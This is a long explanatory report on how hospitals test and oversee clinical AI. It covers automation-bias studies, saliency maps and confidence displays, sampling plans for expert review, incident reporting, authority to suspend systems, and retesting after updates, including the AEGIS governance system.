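Clinicians will notice most failures in the first two rows, and cheap tests can find many of them before deployment. The lower rows deserve more of the testing budget because clinicians won't reliably catch those failures. Many of them need domain-specific tests, but mild blur, which general tests cover, can also produce a plausible wrong finding, so general tests can also reveal failures that clinicians would miss.

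Omissions are especially hard to catch because they give the reader nothing to disagree with. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) report an extreme example in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. At the thresholds set on NIH images, one model flagged 42.4% of the NIH X-rays that showed fluid in the lungs (oedema), but only 0.8% of the Stanford X-rays that did. It still ranked the Stanford images well, with an AUC above 0.82. A doctor using this model at Stanford would have seen hardly any flags for oedema, as if hardly any patients had it. Testing the model on images from another hospital would have exposed the problem, as would counting its outputs.

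AI scribes, which draft notes from the conversation between doctor and patient, make both kinds of invisible error. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that the scribes it tested most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms. Less often, they added a plausible diagnosis or symptom that nobody had mentioned. A doctor who checks the day's notes in the evening may no longer remember which patient said what.

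### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led one to reject it. Researchers measure it by showing clinicians both correct and wrong outputs and comparing the answers they give after each.

The best-known example in imaging is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

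In October 2026, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues reported a smaller study of 20 radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Each resident read 15 invented breast cases, written as text, with a cancer risk estimate that was either right or deliberately wrong. They then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. The table shows the share of correct answers in both studies.

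| Readers | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 2023, mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 2023, mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| 2026, written cases: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| 2026, written cases: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The advanced residents did far better when given wrong advice than the very experienced radiologists in 2023. The most likely reason is that the residents' written cases already described the findings. A low risk estimate visibly contradicts a description of a suspicious mass, and the wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by a median of 41 percentage points. The 2023 radiologists had to interpret the image themselves before they could notice an error. The later result is therefore weak evidence that senior radiologists will catch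 errors on real scans, and it comes from only ten advanced residents.

The early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, with a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for the advanced group. Even so, when the AI's risk estimate for a cancer was wrong, they chose the correct next step in only 12 of 25 answers, compared with 23 of 25 when it was right. Doubting the AI may not help a junior doctor who has no firm answer of their own.

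In both studies, the AI's advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a product, which could have made readers either more wary or more confused than they would be at work. The results above include no group that worked without AI, so they show how readers did with wrong advice compared with right advice, but not how they would have done alone.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,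 compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The groups' scores for the leading diagnosis alone were 76.1% and 90.5%, respectively.

These averages include the three cases with unaltered recommendations. If both groups did equally well on those, the first group correctly diagnosed only about 62% of the altered cases. That would still be most of them, but NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the error.

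### A catch rate from real errors

Deliberate errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes on its own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own errors. Its system, CORA, answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The 46 physicians first answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

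Chanda and colleagues report that physicians resisted CORA's wrong advice 64.6% of the time, but that figure covers only the 48 decisions in which the physician started with the right answer. Their counts also imply 44 decisions in which CORA and the physician were both wrong at first, and the physician ended up right in none of them. The table combines all the decisions.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
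|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

By this count the catch rate was 34%, about half the published figure. The difference matters for robustness because a fault that makes a case hard for the model may also make it hard for the physician, who then has no correct answer to compare with the model's.

The results also show why doctors can't judge a tool's reliability by whether it helps them overall. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions. If it had been wrong three times as often and the doctors had behaved the same way, their average accuracy would still have risen by about three points.

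### When clinicians correct the AI

Clinicians are sometimes more sceptical of AI than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a commercial AI product or another radiologist had read each case first and marked anything suspicious. The second reader saw the marks and made the final decision. One member of the team works for the product's maker.

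The study compared second readings after an AI's first opinion with second readings after a radiologist's. When the first opinion was equally wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from the AI. They raised accuracy from 74.0% to 80.8% when the AI read first, but only from 84.5% to 85.0% when a radiologist did. The AI's errors were mostly false alarms, which second readers may have found easier to dismiss.

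How often they dismissed a false alarm depended on what the AI had marked:

- 63% for benign macrocalcifications, which are large calcium deposits (29 of 46)
- 46% for benign microcalcifications, which are small ones (81 of 177)
- 21% for benign masses (9 of 42)

A single catch rate would hide this threefold difference. If a new scanner made the AI raise more false alarms about calcium deposits, radiologists would dismiss many of those alarms. If the scanner made the AI mistake more benign masses for malignant ones, most of the false alarms would lead to unnecessary recalls. A hospital should therefore set a stricter pass mark for masses than for calcium deposits.

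Second readers caught missed cancers less often than false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, they found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%) and dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%). These counts are rough because they imply more first-reader errors than the reported accuracies do.

Scepticism also did harm, because second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had marked. Whether scepticism would do more good than harm in a screening programme is uncertain, because more than a third of the women in this study had cancer, and readers who expect many cancers probably look harder. The readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which normally help.

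### Explanations and citations

A common proposal is to show clinicians why the model reached its answer. For images, this often means a saliency map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output. Proponents hope a radiologist will distrust a model if the map shows that it diagnosed pneumonia from the corner of the film.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps contain information that separates correct flags from wrong ones. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and checked whether the maps for correct flags were more concentrated. For one common type of map and their convolutional network, this measure had an AUC of 0.48 at the NIH and 0.49 at Stanford, no better than guessing, and 0.62 in Hanoi. A simple measure of confidence, the distance between the same network's output and its threshold, had an AUC between 0.61 and 0.69.

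The relation between the maps and correctness even reversed between hospitals. At the NIH, once confidence was taken into account, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, while in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. A radiologist who learned at one hospital what a trustworthy map looks like could be misled at another. The study had no human readers, and a radiologist might see more in a map than how much of it falls on the chest. But the maps' brightest points fell in the right place for only 57.5% of findings at best, compared with 88.8% for radiologists' own marks.

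In experiments, explanations do little to help people catch an AI's errors. A randomised vignette study in *JAMA* in 2023, cited by Chapagai and colleagues, found that explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice. Participants followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of trials with the plainest version and 66.9% with the richest. The improvement came from greater willingness to follow the AI, as they were no better at telling correct advice from wrong. When they overruled the AI, its advice had been correct about two thirds of the time. The experiment did not take place in a clinic, so it is only indirect evidence about doctors.

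Explanations can still raise average accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 2.8 points higher in balanced accuracy when the AI explained its diagnosis in terms dermatologists use than when they did the same task with an AI that gave no explanation. Average accuracy can rise even if clinicians catch a smaller share of the AI's errors, because a good model is usually right and clinicians gain by following it.

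Citations had a similar effect in Chanda and colleagues' study. Physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so a persuasive wrong answer may have affected both that judgement and their decision. Still, a real citation makes a doubtful wrong answer look plausible, so the failure is harder to see.

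### Confidence displays

Confidence was more useful than saliency maps for filtering out false flags. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated saliency maps lowered it to 50.3%. Even the confident flags were wrong too often for a radiologist to safely stop checking them.

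A 2026 randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a confidence display on 72 AI-trained physicians. They worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

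This is the most direct evidence for any of these remedies, but the size of the benefit in practice is unclear. The trial combined two cues, so either could account for most of the benefit. The errors were also inserted deliberately, and three other models may detect such errors more easily than those that language models tend to share. A traffic light based on the five models in Fang and colleagues' brain-bleed study would have shown green for 23% of the product's errors, and a doctor who trusted it might have checked them less carefully than with no light.

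### Reading the case first

A clinician who reads a scan before seeing the AI's output has an independent opinion to compare with it, and some chance of noticing a finding the AI left out. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the effect of this order with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's answer, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. Seeing the AI's answer first had an adjusted advantage of 3.0 points over answering first, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The advantage was clearer on the final diagnosis and next steps, at 8.9 points.

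These results don't show which order catches more errors. The AI scored about 87% by itself, so following its advice early will usually help. Reading the case first should help most when the AI is wrong, but the trial did not report those cases separately. In the trial, consulting the AI second lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised it in 52.

Forming an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't guarantee that clinicians will catch its errors either. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians wrote down an answer before they saw CORA's, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

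The order can also affect the AI's answers. When physicians entered their own answers first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Agreement when the physician goes first is therefore weak evidence that either is right. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should keep the clinician's answer out of the model's input.

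### Warnings about untested conditions

Software could also warn the clinician when a scan differs from those the hospital tested, for example because it comes from a new scanner. No published trial appears to have measured whether such warnings help clinicians catch more errors, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, telling second readers that the first reader was an AI raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

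A warning's value also depends on how often it is a false alarm. Suppose the new scanner produces 100 of every 1,000 scans, and a statistical check flags 80 of these along with 90 of the 900 ordinary scans. If each warning on a new scan restores the catch rate from 30% to 60%, the rate of errors that reach patients from the new scanner falls from 8.4% to 5.5%. But more than half of the warnings would be for ordinary scans, and radiologists might soon ignore the warnings.

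A check of the scanner's name and software version would flag all 100 new scans and no others, reducing the figure to 4.8% if radiologists responded the same way. It would miss faults that the scan file doesn't record, such as patient movement, so a hospital may need both checks.

If the hospital has not tested the product on a certain kind of scan, it can withhold the AI's output and have radiologists read those scans unaided. The radiologists lose the AI's help until testing is complete, but nobody has to rely on a tired reader noticing a warning.

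## Organised human review of a deployed system

A radiologist who corrects a faulty draft protects one patient, but may not know that colleagues are correcting the same fault every day. In system-level oversight, people with the authority to change or stop a system review its behaviour over many cases. To set this up, a hospital must decide which cases to review, how often, who reviews them, and who may restrict or stop the system.

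Experts can seldom review all of a deployed system's output. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe an AI coach that has had 352,649 conversations with therapy clients between sessions. Three of the five researchers work for its maker, Grow Therapy. The researchers argue against having clinicians read every conversation, because people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

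A second language model scores every conversation with the coach, and psychologists and social workers read a selection. They read safety events first, and see low-scoring and unusually long conversations more often than others. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline. The reviewers noticed that the safety software was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and that the coach tended to side with the client in quarrels. The second fault is much easier to see across many conversations, because a single sympathetic reply may look harmless.

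### Random, directed and disagreement samples

In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) described the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse. No published study appears to have compared ways of choosing cases for review, so the comparison here relies on arithmetic. Suppose, as before, that a model errs on 2% of scans from a hospital's usual scanners and 12% of scans from a new scanner, which produces 5% of all scans.

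A random sample of 200 scans will include about ten from the new scanner. The chance that it includes no errors from that scanner is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.12)²⁰⁰ = 0.994²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

The review therefore misses the fault entirely about 30% of the time. Even when it includes an error caused by the fault, reviewers may not see a pattern, because they would find about five errors in all, compared with four if the new scanner were as good as the others.

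A directed sample comes from a condition that the robustness specification marks as risky. If the AI makes errors on 12% of scans from the new scanner, reviewers who check 59 of those scans have about a one in 1,900 chance (0.88⁵⁹) of finding no errors. A sample of 59 is the smallest with at least a 95% chance of including an error when the true error rate is 5%.

One error doesn't prove that the scanner is the problem, because the model also errs on ordinary scans. The hospital could investigate if reviewers find four or more errors among the 59. At an error rate of 12%, they would find that many about 93% of the time, and at the usual 2%, only about 3% of the time.

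Both general and domain-specific conditions can supply directed samples, such as drafts whose requests contained typos and scans of patients with metal implants.

Directed samples miss faults in conditions that nobody listed. If the model also fails on scans from one of the usual scanners after a software update, reviewers won't find that fault in 59 scans from the new scanner. Directed samples also can't give the hospital's overall error rate unless someone weights the results by each group's share of scans, which here gives 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.5%. Reviewers who know which scanner is suspected of causing errors may judge its scans more harshly, so the hospital should mix in some ordinary scans and hide which scanner produced each one.

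The third option is to review cases where the clinician changed the AI's output. The table shows what reviewers would find on average in 200 cases of each kind. It is based on three assumptions: clinicians catch 60% of the model's errors on the usual scanners and 30% on the new one, they wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, and reviewers recognise every error.

| Sample of 200 cases | Model's errors found | Of these, from the new scanner | Of these, not corrected by the clinician |
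|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| New scanner only | 24 | 24 | 17 |
| Clinician changed the output | 115 | 16 | 0 |

Disagreements between clinicians and the model are the easiest source of errors to learn from, but clinicians have already corrected those errors. The errors that reached patients are all in cases where the clinician accepted the output. Disagreements also understate how much worse the model does on the new scanner. Clinicians change 4.5% of its outputs on that scanner and 2.2% on the others, so the rate of changes only doubles while the model's error rate rises sixfold. Disagreement with other models, as in Fang and colleagues' brain-bleed study, would help because it doesn't depend on the clinician noticing the error.

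A hospital can combine the three. This schedule is illustrative:

| Cases | Number | When |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | Every month |
| Each risky condition | 59 | When the condition first arises, then once a year |
| Disagreements | 20 | Every month |
| Incident reports | All | Within one working day |

Reviewing fifty random cases a month will find an unlisted fault slowly. If the fault were as common and as harmful as the new scanner's, the 600 cases reviewed in a year would have a 97% chance of including at least one error it caused.

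### Checking the reviewers

A reviewer who sees the AI's draft first is open to automation bias, just as the clinician who signed the report was. The reviewer should therefore be a different radiologist, who reads the scan before seeing either the draft or the signed report. A second reading won't reveal a lesion that the scanner's software has smoothed out of the image, so for such cases the hospital needs later evidence, such as biopsies and follow-up scans.

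In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, questions how much protection nominal human review provides.

Double reading gives an estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 59 scans, each finds six errors, and four of those are the same. The estimated total is

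errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both = 6 × 6 ÷ 4 = 9

Together the two reviewers found eight errors, so they probably missed about one, and each reviewer alone caught about two thirds. The true total may be higher, because the formula assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, but both are likely to miss the hardest ones.

### From alarm to decision

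The framework by Gaube and colleagues includes a worked example of AI that looks for bleeding and signs of stroke on head CT scans. The reporting radiologists check individual outputs. Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers review the pattern across outputs weekly or monthly, and also after an incident, a software update or a sudden change in performance. The table shows the framework's steps beside the scanner example, in which the new scanner produces 100 scans a week.

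| Step | Head CT example | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Changes in alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, IT tickets, slower processing | Radiologists change 4.5% of outputs instead of 2.2% |
| Interpretation | Reviewers separate chance variation from drift or bias | Seven errors in a directed sample of 59, when about one was expected |
| Risk assessment | How widespread, persistent and clinically serious the problem is | About eight uncorrected errors a week |
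| Action | Retrain the model, change its alerts, narrow its use or suspend it | Withhold the AI's output on scans from this scanner |

The interpretation step matters because similar signals can have different causes. Gaube and colleagues list drift, mismatched data, a misleading interface, heavy workload and poor training. Retraining the model would not fix an interface that leads radiologists to misread the model's output.

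Someone on duty also needs the power to suspend the AI on the day reviewers confirm a fault, with a committee reviewing the decision afterwards. If only a monthly committee can act, and reviewers confirm a fault the day after it meets, about 34 more uncorrected errors could occur before the next meeting. In the framework's shorter radiology example, the clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected uses, informs the digital health team and reports to the vendor.

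Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. A radiology department and an IT department could easily do the same. These exercises suggest that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but they don't show that hospitals using it catch more faults or harm fewer patients.

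### Who may restrict or stop the system

Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions that someone must be responsible for: overriding the AI in one case, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to use again. In the Grow Therapy coach, the software pauses a conversation when it detects a serious risk, but the client's therapist decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also turn the coach off for one client or for all their clients.

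How much to suspend depends on how clinicians perform without the AI. Suppose unaided radiologists err on 3% of scans. With the AI, their final error rate on the new scanner is about 9.3%, including errors they introduce themselves, so turning the AI off there would prevent about six errors a week. On the usual scanners, their final error rate with the AI is about 1.8%. If those scanners produce 1,900 scans a week, turning the AI off there too would add about 23 errors a week, leaving the hospital worse off than if it had kept the AI on everywhere.

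A partial suspension requires knowing where the fault lies, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that overall accuracy can hide this. If a fault could kill patients and nobody can yet tell which scans are affected, a full suspension for a few days may be better.

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes setting in advance the triggers for suspending or retiring a system, with named clinical and technical owners and a way to return to an earlier version. A fixed trigger, such as four errors in 59 scans, makes it harder for a committee to explain away a bad result. It also guards against what Gaube and colleagues call normalisation of deviance, in which staff get so used to a fault that they stop seeing it as one. The proposal has no results from practice yet.

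Staff who are authorised to switch off the AI also need a practical way to do it. If a product runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital needs to be able to switch it off without waiting for the vendor. The hospital also needs to practise working without the AI, because a department that has reorganised its reading list around AI alerts may struggle when they stop.

### Incident reports

Planned samples show only what happened in the chosen cases. Staff can report a fault in any case, including cases that nobody thought to sample, if they notice the fault and know where to report it.

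*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how a clinician's report led to a repair in Hyperscribe, an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical. Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and changed the speech-recognition provider, and complaints about such errors fell sharply. Because they made both changes, it isn't clear from the complaints which one helped more.

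Over three months, clinicians sent in 107 comments on Hyperscribe. Error reports fell from 79% of comments to 30%, and positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. The product probably improved, but these are shares of voluntary comments, not error rates. The share of error reports would also fall if clinicians grew tired of reporting the same fault.

In August 2026, ECRI (2026) published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in healthcare quality, safety, risk or compliance. Of these, 31% said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

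These figures count people, not outputs, so they don't measure how often AI makes errors. A respondent who saw one bad output in 10,000 counts the same as one who saw 100. The most worrying figure may be the 35% who were unsure, because many of them work in jobs meant to detect such problems. If they can't tell whether an output was wrong, a low number of incident reports is weak evidence that a system is safe.

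At the same time, ECRI announced that its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken confidential reports about medical devices since 1972, now explicitly accepts reports of AI errors and near misses. Clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, ECRI informs manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. Collecting reports from many hospitals could reveal a fault that each has seen only once. According to Health Data Management, ECRI had begun to receive reports about AI by November.

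A reporting system helps only if clinicians know about it. In the UK, a national commission on AI regulation received 761 responses to a call for evidence. According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, the responses showed that many clinicians did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, the country's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices, already covers devices with AI.

### Why reports cannot establish cause

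In February 2026, Reuters reported on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the three years or so before its makers added AI in 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing and claim that the AI contributed.

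The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold, but this does not show that the AI made operations more dangerous. If surgeons used the device nine times as often, the rate per operation would not have changed. Staff may also have become more willing to report problems, or other parts of the device may have changed. The reports are unconfirmed and may be incomplete, and the FDA does not intend them to be used to determine causes. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says they show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

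The reports don't rule out the AI as a cause either. A rise this large is a good reason to investigate, and an investigator would want the number of operations with and without the AI, the software version used in each, and a record comparing the instruments' positions according to the system with their actual positions.

Hospitals can collect this kind of evidence for their own systems. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends that an incident review reconstruct the whole pathway, not just check whether the model was right. For an MRI report, the hospital would keep the scan, the software version, the AI's draft, the radiologist's edits and a record of what happened to the patient. It can then run the same scan through the earlier version. If the earlier version reports the scan correctly every time and the new one gets it wrong, the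 update is the likely cause of the bad draft, though not necessarily of any injury to the patient.

Recalls are stronger evidence of a defect than reports, but they don't necessarily show whether the AI was at fault either. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, when a hospital will have had little time to collect its own random sample.

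### Whether hospitals do this

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live.

That conclusion goes too far. Yesil does not name the review, so readers can't check what it counted as a formal mechanism or how long after launch the studies ended. A study may also have had oversight without reporting it. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how clinical staff take part in such projects, found that studies reported this involvement inconsistently and often selectively. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and described everything, finding no oversight in any of them would be compatible with up to about 22% of deployments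 having it. The practice does exist, since the teams behind the Grow Therapy coach and Hyperscribe both describe continuing input from clinicians.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a US national sample with a seemingly much better result. In 2024, 58.1% of hospitals in the sample monitored AI after implementation, although most of those had no continuous check for drift. The 58.1% figure is second-hand, and the same passage calls 47.4% a majority, so the figure needs checking against the original survey. Monitoring can also be fully automatic, and neither figure shows how many hospitals have clinicians regularly review cases.

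### The cost in expert hours

Shah and colleagues give one of the few detailed accounts of the time and money that expert review takes. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing scoring criteria for 823 Hyperscribe cases, with a median of 18 minutes per case. Computing for the whole project cost about $25,000. The clinicians' time would have cost about $92,000 at the rate of roughly $100 an hour implied by the paper's figures. The clinicians were building a test and compared several drafts of each note, so reviewing a single live case may take less time.

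At 18 minutes a case, a random sample of 200 takes 60 hours to review and a directed sample of 59 takes about 18 hours. The 70 monthly cases in the illustrative schedule would take 21 hours, plus about 18 hours for each new condition and the time spent on incident reports.

If a directed sample leads the hospital to withhold the AI on the new scanner four weeks sooner than it otherwise would have, it prevents about 25 wrong reports and takes roughly 40 minutes of expert time for each. But most equipment changes may be harmless. If only one in ten brings a fault this serious, finding one will take about 180 hours, or seven hours for each wrong report prevented.

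Seven hours of review is easier to justify when it catches a missed brain bleed than when it catches a clumsy sentence in an appointment letter. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests matching oversight to clinical risk. Administrative tasks may need only an audit afterwards, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks before anyone acts on the output.

Language models could do some of the work. In Shah and colleagues' project, scoring criteria written by a model cost about two cents per case, compared with $29.50 for each set written by a clinician. A model that screens live cases may have the same weaknesses as the model it checks, so clinicians would still have to read a random sample of the cases it passes.

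Hospitals could also share the work. If six hospitals install the same scanner and use the same product version, each could review ten scans in about three hours, and together they would have a full directed sample of 60. They would first need to confirm that their scanner settings match, since a fault that depends on one hospital's settings would appear in only that hospital's ten scans.

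## Retesting after changes, and what regulators require

Every test and review covers one version of a product in one setting. The maker may later retrain the model, a supplier may replace the language model inside the product, or the hospital may buy a new scanner. Each change calls for a different amount of retesting.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New version of the product | Every test |
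| New version of a supplier's model inside the product | Every test |
| New scanner or scanner software | Scanner and artefact tests, on local scans |
| New laboratory codes or units | Checks of the input data, then cases that use those results |
| New alarm threshold | Nothing, if the hospital stored the model's scores and can recalculate the results |

The first two rows require every test because nobody can predict which abilities a retrained model has lost. Shah and colleagues ran each candidate version of their AI scribe on the full set of test cases before release. They still need clinicians' comments because stored cases can't show how the scribe performs during live consultations.

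A supplier may change its model without telling the hospital. To address this, the consultancy Innolitics suggested to the FDA in 2024 that a performance test be repeated every night (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). A hospital could run a smaller version without an answer key by comparing the model's outputs on 100 stored cases with those from the night before. If the model's randomness is switched off, a sudden jump in changed outputs suggests a new version, and the hospital can then run the full test set.

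### Incident cases and hidden cases

Real incidents make good test cases. For example, a tester could add the conversation in which Shah and colleagues' scribe confused a father's history with the patient's. Variants about a sister's diabetes or a husband's drinking would help check whether the repair works only for the original wording.

Incident cases need a separate score because the old version failed all of them, so almost any new version will do better on them. Suppose two versions are each right on 90% of 500 ordinary cases, and the tester adds 50 incidents from the old version. The old version now scores 450 out of 550, or 82%. If the new version gets 45 of the incidents right, it scores 495, or 90%. The new version appears eight points better, although it does no better on ordinary cases.

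Part of the set should stay hidden from the maker until it has chosen which version to release. If a maker tries ten versions that are all truly 90% accurate and picks the one with the best score on 500 cases, that score will be about 92% by luck alone. This overestimate is smaller if the versions mostly fail on the same cases. The hidden part gives a fair estimate because the maker did not use it to choose the version.

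### When a better average hides a loss

The tester should run the old and new versions on the same cases and count the answers that each change fixes or breaks. Here is an invented comparison for the MRI report copilot.

| Test | Cases | Old version correct | New version correct | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scans | 250 | 235 | 242 | 10 | 3 |
| Typos and paraphrases | 200 | 180 | 191 | 14 | 3 |
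| Scans from a less common vendor | 100 | 88 | 90 | 5 | 3 |
| Metal streaks | 50 | 37 | 29 | 1 | 9 |
| All | 600 | 540 | 552 | 30 | 18 |

Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but accuracy on scans with metal streaks falls from 74% to 58%. These scans are a twelfth of the set, so the 16-point drop lowers the average by only 1.3 points. A hospital that looked only at the average would install the update, and its patients with metal hips would get less accurate reports.

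The loss could still be due to chance. If the update made no difference to these scans, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time, and the chance of seeing such a split in at least one of the four groups would be about 8%. The tester should therefore repeat the metal test on new cases. Radiologists should also read all 18 broken reports, since one missed tumour may matter more than several repaired measurements.

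### AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns such comparisons into decisions. The team, based mainly at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October. One part of the system manages the data and retrains the model, another measures performance and drift, and the third applies the decision rules.

AEGIS keeps a fixed test set that never enters training. Each new batch of patients first serves as a test of current conditions and then joins the training data. After each retraining, the system checks the new version in this order and stops at the first problem:

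| Check | Decision |
|---|---|
| The new version falls below a safety minimum | Reject |
| It is close to a minimum, or clearly worse than the first approved version | Refer for clinical review |
| The incoming data have shifted moderately, or a fairness or explainability score is too low | Approve with conditions, such as closer monitoring |
| No problem found | Approve |

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs poorly on the newest batch, does clearly worse there than on the fixed set, or faces a very large shift in its inputs. The worst outcome is a rejection with an alarm, because the current version may be unsafe and no replacement is ready.

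The team tried AEGIS on two tasks. One was predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the records of 20,336 intensive-care patients at one hospital. The fixed set contained 4,067 of these patients. The minimum sensitivity was 65%, and a fall of more than 1.5 percentage points from the first version's 72.3% was meant to trigger a clinical review.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision |
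|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First training set | 72.3% | 93.3% | Approve |
| 1–5 | More patients from the same hospital | 74.2–75.3% | 92.6–93.2% | Approve |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | Approve with conditions |
| 7 | Same hospital as at first | 70.2% | 95.0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 69.7% | 95.6% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Same hospital as at first | 82.4% | 85.6% | Approve |
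| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | Reject, with alarm |

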